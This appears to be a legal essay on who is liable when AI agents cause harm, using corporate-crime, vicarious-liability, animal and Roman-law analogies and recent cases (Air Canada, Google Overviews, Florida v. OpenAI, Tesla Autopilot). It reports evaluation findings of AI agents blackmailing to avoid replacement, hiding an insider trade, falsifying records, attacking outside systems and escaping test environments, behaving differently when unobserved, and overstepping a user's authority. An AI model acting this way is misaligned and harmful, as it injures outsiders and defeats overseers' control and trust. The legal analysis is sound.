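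The objection applies only partly to the real break-ins, because nobody created those victims for a test. But the break-ins also happened during hacking exercises, with safeguards off and often with no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as serious. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

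In a negligence claim, a developer that has read these studies can hardly argue that nobody could have expected an agent with an impossible task to attack an outsider. But Learned Hand's formula also requires the probability of harm, *P*, and tests built to provoke misconduct do not provide an estimate of it.

### The nearest mental states

An AI agent has no mental state that a court would recognise, so we can use the Model Penal Code only to work out what a prosecutor might argue if a human had done the same things. The blackmail comes closest to purpose, because the agent made the threat to avoid being replaced. GPT-4's insider trade is also close to purpose, since a human trader who used the tip and then hid the reason could hardly claim it was an accident. A human recruiter who rewrote the patients' results would have falsified the records purposely, but would at most have been reckless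 about the danger to anyone who joined an unsuitable trial.

Someone who behaved like Opus 4.7 would have a better defence. He would have known the company was real but believed he had permission, and that sincere mistake could defeat a charge of knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. It would not help him much against a negligence claim, because he never checked whether he had permission.

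Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. A human hacker who wrote in his notes that his victims were simulated could deny knowing that they were real, and a jury would have to decide whether he believed what he wrote. They might doubt him if, like the model, he admitted possible harm twice as often when told that his answer would stay private. In AISI's replays, the model could say that a real person would suffer when researchers asked it separately from the task. That looks like knowledge, but it shows what the model could work out when asked, and the model may not have considered the harm before acting.

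That difference also separates recklessness from negligence. Anthropic calls the models' conduct reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. The Code's definition is narrower and requires conscious disregard of a risk. AISI found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model. The closest human equivalent for the other attacks is negligence, as it is for most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*.

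A court could judge the state of mind of the participants who turned the dial towards profit. Those who wanted the machine to lie acted with purpose, and those who suspected it would lie and let it proceed look reckless. A manager who gives an agent a sales target and deliberately avoids asking how it will be met is in much the same position.

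## When companies and their officers are guilty without ill will

American courts have sometimes convicted managers who had done nothing worse than trust their staff. The leading case concerned rats in a food warehouse.

### The Baltimore warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to tell him that rodents were getting into the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found droppings along the walls, gaps under the doors and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jell-O. The FDA wrote again, and Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the matter. When the inspectors came back in March 1972, the warehouse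 was cleaner but still had rodents.

Prosecutors charged Acme and Park under the federal food law. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he left hygiene to "dependable subordinates" and did not think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury had not been required to find any wrongful action by Park. The US Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975).

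Under the *Park* test, prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not show that he took part in it or knew about it. He can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct it, since the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". If he produces evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. That defence would not have been easy for Park. The Court remarked in a footnote that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to ensure basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

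Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, accepted that an officer could be guilty without knowing that anything was wrong. He objected that the jury never had to find that Park had been careless. The trial judge had told the jurors to convict if Park was "responsible" and had let them decide what the word meant, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if he was guilty. Park's fine was small, but a first offence carried up to a year in prison and a second up to three. In 2016 a federal appeals court relied on *Park* when it upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose eggs had spread salmonella. Prosecutors had not claimed that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

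### How a company can have a guilty mind

Most serious crimes, including fraud, require a mental state, and a company has no mind. Courts and legislatures have therefore made rules for treating a human being's mental state as the company's.

Suppose a company sells used cars online and has an AI agent answer buyers' questions, with instructions to sell as many cars as possible. Buyers tend to back out when they learn that a car was flooded, so the agent starts telling them that flooded cars have never been under water. Nobody at the company asked it to lie, but a salesman who did the same would be committing fraud.

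In the United States the basic rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railway had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The railway argued that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because companies by then did most of the country's business and could not sensibly be immune. Federal courts now hold a company guilty if an employee or other legal agent commits a crime in the course of the work and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. The rule resembles an employer's civil liability for its employees' torts. The car seller benefited from the lies, but the rule also requires a person who committed the fraud, and the staff who wrote the AI agent's instructions wanted sales and did not intend to deceive anyone.

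Under a second doctrine, collective knowledge, courts add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report these withdrawals but did not. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing something by dividing the information among its staff.

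At the car company, a mechanic may know which cars were flooded, and an engineer may have noticed that the agent describes every car as dry. Between them they know that some of the agent's statements are false. But fraud requires an intent to deceive, and neither of them has one. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government add up what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Collective knowledge is more useful for proving offences like the bank's, where the company itself had a duty to do something and failed to do it. It would not have greatly changed the case over the Hugging Face intrusion either, since, as far as is known, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents would enter Hugging Face.

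The federal test for wilful blindness, which LASST would have to meet, comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case in which a manufacturer copied SEB's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge, and deliberately set the standard above recklessness and negligence. The test would cover a sales manager who suspected that the agent was lying and switched off the chat records to avoid finding out, but not one who never wondered why the flooded cars were selling so well.

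### The British rules

HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that English courts traditionally found a company guilty only if someone representing its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. This made large companies hard to convict, since their directors seldom handle the details. In December 2023 Parliament made a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the same rule has applied to all offences since 29 June 2026.

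According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term "senior manager" is likely to cover individuals who play a significant part in decisions about how a substantial part of the business is run. Their job titles are not decisive. An AI agent in charge of all a company's sales might do this kind of work, but it would not be an individual and could not commit an offence.

Parliament has also created offences of failing to prevent someone else's crime, first for bribery, then for helping people evade tax, and since September 2025 for fraud. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2023), a large organisation is guilty if "a person who is associated" with it commits a fraud intended to benefit it. Gateley's *Corporate criminal liability* says that the intended beneficiary can also be a client, and that an associated person can be an employee, a subsidiary or anyone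 else who performs services for the organisation. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) calls this strict liability, because prosecutors need not show that any senior person knew of the fraud. But the organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

This offence depends on a person having committed fraud, and in law the car seller's agent is not a person. The case otherwise seems to fit, since the agent was performing services for the seller and the seller's managers failed to stop the false statements. Since the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a machine, but Parliament has not changed the law so that a machine itself commits fraud when it gives someone false information.

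Parliament could close this gap by making companies criminally liable when an AI agent does something that would be fraud if a person did it. A company could then use the existing defence of reasonable procedures if it proved in court that it had tested and monitored its agent properly, so the offence would mostly catch careless companies.

### Treating software as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a more general solution. He warns that companies will become harder to hold liable as they replace employees with algorithms. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he draws on the philosophical idea that a notebook someone relies on to remember things can be part of that person's mind. He argues by analogy that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.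 In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it.

The car seller would probably be convicted under the two proposals together. The agent would count as an employee, its apparent aim of deceiving buyers would count as the company's intent, and the rule from *New York Central* would make the company criminally liable for what the agent did. It is less clear how the proposals would apply to the underlying model's developer, which also has some control over the agent and earns money whenever the car seller uses it. Diamantis does not want to make the software itself a legal person, an idea he argued against in an earlier article with Joanna Bryson and Thomas Grant.

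*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a rival approach, which uses an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. It treats how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how the system predicts results as a proxy for foresight, and the system's safety features as a proxy for care. Mukherjee and Chang then map the connections between developers, deployers and users to divide the blame. If the car seller's instructions rewarded sales and contained nothing about honesty, that would count against whoever wrote them.

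The two approaches would disagree about a careful company. If the car seller had prohibited false statements, tested the agent thoroughly and read samples of its chats, Mukherjee and Chang would find little human fault. Diamantis would treat the company as if a well-trained salesman had lied, and under *New York Central* good training is no defence. That seems acceptable if the company must repay the buyers, but a fraud conviction is harder to accept when no human meant to deceive anyone. Mukherjee and Chang have the opposite difficulty, because a missing instruction about honesty is good evidence of carelessness but not of the intent that fraud requires.

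### The driver and the company

When no rule makes the company criminally liable, prosecutors may only be able to charge the person closest to the accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Some months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and the one person in this car, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

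Federal investigators put Vasquez's inattention first among the causes, but also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers. In 2019 prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Mukherjee and Chang recount. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of probation.

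Mukherjee and Chang cite the case to show that blame can fall on the most visible human, however little control that person had over the machine. Vasquez had some control, since the car had a brake pedal and the job was to watch the road. But other people had decided how the software treated pedestrians and how many people each car needed to watch the road. Employer attribution was a poor fit, because looking at a phone did not benefit Uber. A rule like the one in *Park* would have directed attention to whoever had the authority to keep a second person in the car. It would not have supported a homicide charge, though, because *Park* concerned a regulatory offence that, unlike homicide, required no guilty mind.

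### Florida's case against OpenAI's chief executive

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to hold both OpenAI and the person who runs it responsible. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into the company over its chatbot's exchanges with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. According to Newsday, he conceded that ChatGPT is not a person but said he still had to find out whether anyone was criminally culpable. OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting. To convict the company of a crime that requires intent or knowledge, prosecutors would have to find someone there with that state of mind, and no employee wrote the chatbot's replies.

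This difficulty is smaller in the civil suit that followed on 1 June. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Nine of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) name Altman, including those for negligence, gross negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The exception is the count for fraudulent misrepresentation.

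Florida's central allegation about Altman concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The state says that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and replaced months of safety testing with a single week. It alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". If Florida can prove this, it does not need a rule as severe as the one in *Park*, where the officer had made no comparable decision about the rats. An officer who personally commits a tort is generally liable for it, whether or not the company is liable too. The product liability counts fit an individual less well, because that law is aimed at commercial sellers, and OpenAI, not Altman, supplies ChatGPT.

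Other parts of the complaint are closer to *Park*. Florida's allegation that Altman "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the conduct rests partly on his position. The state also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer protection law. This is in effect a negligence standard, because the statute defines a violation as willful if the defendant knew or "should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

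OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, citing the Hugging Face intrusion among other incidents (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No outlet had reported a decision on the injunction by early December.

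### What officers accept with the post

Many lawyers find it unjust to punish people who were not at fault. By his own account, Park had asked about the problem and been told that the right person was fixing it. The US Supreme Court replied that the duty was demanding, and perhaps onerous, but no more than the public could expect of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. A company's president can have its warehouse inspected, which shoppers cannot do. Florida similarly argues that OpenAI and Altman took on their duties voluntarily in return for the privilege of selling ChatGPT in the state.

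Taking the job is a good reason to expect more care from a president than from a warehouse hand, but a much weaker reason to punish a president who took that care. Surgeons also accept responsibility for their patients, but a death on the operating table is not automatically a crime. *Park* does not really test the point, because Park bore some fault. The first FDA letter had reached him more than a year and a half before the Baltimore inspection, and nearly all the people responsible for hygiene in Philadelphia were also responsible for it in Baltimore. A jury given the instruction Stewart wanted might well have convicted him for carelessness.

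An officer in charge of AI agents could more easily be blameless than one who has to keep rats out of a building. People know how to keep rats out, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will never lie to a customer or leave its test environment. This would make the impossibility defence very hard to apply, because an officer can always prevent an agent's misconduct by not running the agent. If courts counted that as power to prevent it, the defence would never succeed, but if they didn't, officers could plead impossibility after almost any failure.

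Stewart's version avoids this problem because the jury would ask whether the officer had taken proper care. It would also remove an advantage that knowledge-based rules give managers who hear no bad news. An officer could not defend himself simply by saying that nobody had told him, since a jury could find that he should have made sure somebody would.

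## Air Canada's chatbot and the older rules for servants and animals

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's mistake, although companies have been held responsible for their employees' mistakes for centuries. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers lower fares to people who travel because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, a passenger who had already flown could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price, applied within days and spent the winter asking for a refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

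Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small claims tribunal. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed the airline from liability for information given by its human staff. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often quote his description as the airline's own words.

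Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but courts allow claims for such losses in cases of negligent misrepresentation, where a business carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer reasonably relies on it.

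Rivers found Air Canada liable for its own lack of care, not for a wrong by the chatbot, and his decision binds no other court. He had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, and seems to have inferred the carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

### Google's search summaries

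A German court has since gone further with software that composes its own text. In January 2026, two of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that accompany its search results, described a German publishing house as known for dubious practices and connected it with firms that ran subscription scams. None of the pages they cited made that connection, and the first did not mention the publisher. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that on 28 May the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

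German courts had treated search engines as indirect participants in other people's wrongs, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious one. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the Munich court held Google directly liable because its system had written a new statement instead of listing links. The publishers could not have sued the cited websites over claims the sites never made. The court also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check the sources.

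The order awarded no damages. The court did not decide whether Google would have had to act before anyone complained, because the publishers had already complained through two channels. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

Air Canada and Google had both published the false statements themselves, so the judges could treat those statements as the companies' own. An AI agent that negotiates, buys and complains for a company does work that used to need an employee, and the law has separate rules for employees.

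### Employees, contractors and frolics

To hold an employer vicariously liable, a claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee who committed a tort within the scope of employment.

The main test of who is an employee is control. A bakery can tell its own driver which route to take and how fast to go. If it books a courier firm, it chooses only the destination, so the courier is an independent contractor and the bakery is ordinarily not liable if the courier runs someone down. The right to control how the work is done is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Courts also consider who owns the equipment and whether the worker earns a wage or a fee for each job.

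An act falls within the scope of employment if it is the kind of thing the employer hired the person to do and the person did it at least partly to serve the employer. A driver who speeds to finish his round is acting within that scope, even if his employer has forbidden speeding. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, a cart knocked down a pedestrian after its driver had apparently gone out of his way to visit a friend. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had strayed from his route while on the master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". Lawyers call the first, smaller kind of departure a detour, and the employer is liable for harm the employee causes during it.

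Courts have extended these rules to fraud. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her cottages over to him. Only the clerk profited, but the House of Lords held the firm liable because it had put him in charge of that kind of business.

### A purchasing agent that lies

Suppose a café chain rents an AI agent from a software company to buy its coffee, and tells it to cut costs. The agent falsely reports to a roaster that a delivery arrived mouldy. The roaster refunds $10,000 and, fearing for the rest of the batch, destroys another $60,000 worth. The coffee was fine, and nobody at the chain knew about the report.

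The roaster should get the $10,000 back without proving a tort, since the chain kept good coffee and still owes the price. To recover the $60,000, the roaster must show that someone is liable for the lie.

If the buyer had been a woman employed by the chain, the chain would have had to pay. Complaining about deliveries is part of a buyer's job, and she lied to save her employer money. If she had invented the mould to ruin a roaster she hated, the chain could have argued that she was on a frolic. The lack of hostility therefore helps the claimant, because harm done to meet an employer's target is much easier to treat as part of the job than harm done out of spite.

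If she had been an outside broker who chose her own methods, the roaster would ordinarily have had to sue her rather than the chain. The roaster might still have recovered from the chain if the chain had presented her to suppliers as its representative, since courts often hold a principal liable for lies told with that apparent authority.

The control test gives a less certain answer for the AI agent. The chain set a goal and left the methods to the agent, as a client does with a contractor. But the chain could rewrite the agent's instructions, limit its permissions, read its messages and switch it off, which is more control than any employer has over a person. Since the test depends on the right to control, the agent seems closer to an employee. The false complaint was a way to cut costs, so it falls within the scope of the work and is at most a detour. If the agent had stopped buying coffee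 and spent the chain's money on computing power for a project of its own, that would have been a frolic.

### A tort that no person committed

The roaster would nevertheless lose a claim for vicarious liability, because the rule requires the employee to have committed a tort. A tort is a breach of a legal duty, and the AI agent cannot owe a legal duty because it is not a person.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, confirmed this for English law in a statement published on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers harm that is not deliberate. It does not bind judges, though they will probably consult it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the reasoning that one party can be vicariously liable only for another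 legal person who is itself liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses AI.

The taskforce identified one way round the problem for duties that are non-delegable, where whoever owes the duty remains responsible when someone else does the work. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, though a café chain does not owe one to its coffee supplier. If an AI system harmed a patient, the hospital would probably be liable even if it had used the system carefully. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the hospital might then seek a contribution from a developer that was at fault.

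The roaster could not easily sue for deceit either. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that deceit requires intent or recklessness by the developer or user. The roaster would be left with negligence and would have to prove, as Moffatt did, that the other side took too little care. The roaster might show that the chain let the agent report spoiled goods without a photograph or an employee's approval. If the chain had taken every reasonable precaution, the roaster would bear the $60,000 loss, although it could have recovered the money if a human buyer had told the same lie.

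The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that difference would encourage misconduct, because a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. His argument is strong where an AI agent takes over an existing job, since the supplier was protected before and did not agree to the change.

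Anat Lior, the law professor who thinks courts can infer fault from an AI system's conduct, would reach the same result by applying the employer's rule to AI systems by analogy, treating the people or companies that use them as the principal. The system would not have to be a legal person, because only the rule about who pays would carry over. A court would still need to decide what counts as a wrong by something that owes no duties. The simplest test is whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort. That test assumes an intent to deceive that no human had, which seems acceptable when the only question is who compensates the roaster.

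Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts from the same old categories but would often hold the developer liable. Yao would have courts read the agent's log, which records its instructions and actions, to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. Courts would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether the harmful step was a means to that goal, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation.

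In the coffee case, the log would show a goal (cutting costs) and a false complaint that served it. Yao would compare the chain to a client who hires an independent contractor, and would look for liability first in the company that supplied an agent able to make damaging claims without confirmation. If the agent had pursued a goal of its own instead, Yao would call that a frolic, in which case the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

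Yao's solution suits cases in which the user is the victim. For example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. It would be hard to argue that he authorised the sponsorship. The roaster, however, is a stranger to both companies, and the chain wanted the savings from the lie. If users pay less when they specify only the goal, they will have a reason to give the kind of vague instructions that encouraged cheating in the die-rolling experiments. Making the chain pay first and letting it recover money from a careless developer would avoid that incentive.

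### When the legal agent is a company

When software rather than a person does the harm, claimants can sue the company behind the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American employment discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent and directly liable.

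In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that Workday or its software was prejudiced. Lin reasoned that Workday took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which would not be an agent of an employer who used the program to filter out everyone over forty. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that claims under California law survived in June 2026, and that in July Lin refused Workday an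 immediate appeal. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated.

Workday could object that its customers cannot control an algorithm they are not allowed to see. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that they keep the right to reconfigure the software, audit its results, override its decisions or end the contract. The right to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since any client can dismiss a contractor, but the power to override individual rejections is real control over the work. Chang also points out that agency requires less control than employment does, so a company can be a legal agent without being an employee.

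On this reasoning, the software company in the coffee example might be the chain's legal agent, but that would not be enough for the roaster to win a claim for deceit. Mobley can rely on a statute that bases liability on effects, while the roaster would still have to identify someone who meant to deceive it or did not care whether the report was true.

### Wild animals and Roman slaves

Long before software, courts dealt with harm done by beings that could not be sued. Under the common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a tame one is generally liable only if he was careless or knew that particular animal was dangerous. Solicitors Journal reports a suggestion that a predictable AI tool resembles a tame animal, and that a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions is closer to something more dangerous.

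Neither rule depends on whether the animal is hostile. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which ran after it and knocked down a booth with a woman inside. The elephant was well trained and not hostile, but the English court held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. The judge, Patrick Devlin, said that if a man woke to find a tiger on his bed and had a heart attack, it would not matter that the tiger's intentions were "quite amiable".

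The rule for tame animals would have helped Hugging Face. An owner who knows that a dog has bitten someone is liable for the next bite without further proof of carelessness. OpenAI's staff saw agents escaping in May, so the company arguably knew what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI would reply that the escapes did not show a tendency to cause harm.

The comparison with animals is weaker for sorting AI systems into wild and tame. An elephant counts as wild wherever it goes, but the same AI model can be wild in one setting and tame in another, as OpenAI found when it changed the instructions and software around its models. Animals also cannot tell a roaster that its coffee is mouldy or follow an instruction to cut costs, and the rules about them mainly concern physical injury.

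Roman law treated some human beings as property, so it also had to deal with deception. Slaves ran shops, negotiated and sometimes cheated, but nobody could bring an ordinary civil claim against them. If a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the owner, who could pay the damages or surrender the slave. An owner who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. Holmes thought that surrender came first and that payment began as a way to buy off revenge, as with the blood feud.

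Contracts followed different rules. An owner could let a slave manage a fund called the *peculium*, and people who dealt with the slave could claim up to its value, minus anything the slave owed the owner. They could also recover any benefit the owner had received from the dealings. An owner who appointed a slave to run a business was fully liable for contracts the slave made in the course of it.

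Unlike the animal rules, these rules dealt with someone who, like an AI agent, could understand an instruction and choose a dishonest way of carrying it out, but whom the law would not recognise as a party. The rule for appointed managers is closest to the café chain's position, because the chain had put the agent in charge of buying and expected suppliers to deal with it.

Surrendering the software would be useless, because the café chain could hand over a copy of its agent and start another the same afternoon. An owner who surrendered a slave lost something of value, and the victim gained the slave's labour. The Roman rule was also cruel in a way that surrendering software would not be, because the slave was a human being who could suffer for the wrong.

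### Giving duties to the agent itself

A more radical solution is to impose legal duties on AI systems themselves, as O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI*. An AI agent could have duties without rights, so it would not need to become a full legal person. The paper also proposes that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse when a principal orders them to break one.

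This would answer the objection the UK taskforce described. If the café chain's agent owed the roaster a duty not to lie, its false report would be a breach, and a court could hold the chain liable for it as it would for an employee's breach. Developers would also have a clearer standard to train and test against than a general instruction to behave well.

But people obey a duty partly because they fear what will happen if they break it. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose, so the duty would prevent harm only if training had made the agent obey it. Such training can be unreliable, so someone else would still have to pay for the harm when it failed. In the July intrusion, for example, some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their conduct was unauthorised or unethical and carried on.

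Limited legal personality would go further and let an AI system hold assets and pay damages itself. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that a more recent Law Commission paper raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems.

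Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use such a person to shield themselves from liability. The roaster would win its case against the agent, find that the agent owned nothing, and have no claim against the chain. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof". People can already do something similar with companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi found that the company that owned it had only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance. One man held shares in ten such companies, but the state's highest court held that the facts alleged were not enough to make him personally liable. AI agents would be easier to set up than companies, and a business could create ten thousand of them in an afternoon, each with an empty account.

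Legislators could require every such agent to hold a minimum fund, like a *peculium* that its owner was not allowed to empty. The fund could still fall short, because an agent with access to other companies' computers can cause losses far larger than its owner would willingly set aside. If the law made the owner cover the difference, the roaster would get its $60,000, but the money would come from the café chain. A court could order the chain to pay without making the agent a legal person.

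## The Tesla verdict and the chatbot death suits

Under product liability law, a company may have to pay for harm its software causes, and no one needs to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The claimant must show that a defect caused the injury, but a product can be defective even if it works exactly as its engineers planned. American courts have recently had to apply this idea to cars that steer themselves and to chatbots that teenagers confide in.

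### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple who had got out to look at the sky. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

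The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and keep using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict him.

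Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and McGee's Model S was built as Tesla designed it. The claimants objected mainly to the design itself. They said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

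### A third of the fault and $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable but put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). Lawyers call this way of dividing a loss comparative fault. In Florida each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation.

| Item | Amount |
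|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' whole loss | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67 per cent) | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33 per cent) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages punish the defendant, so they depend on its state of mind. Before awarding them, the jury had to find at least gross negligence, which its instructions defined as "conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of the people at risk, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). This is close to recklessness. Bloom had said before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit.

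Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December.

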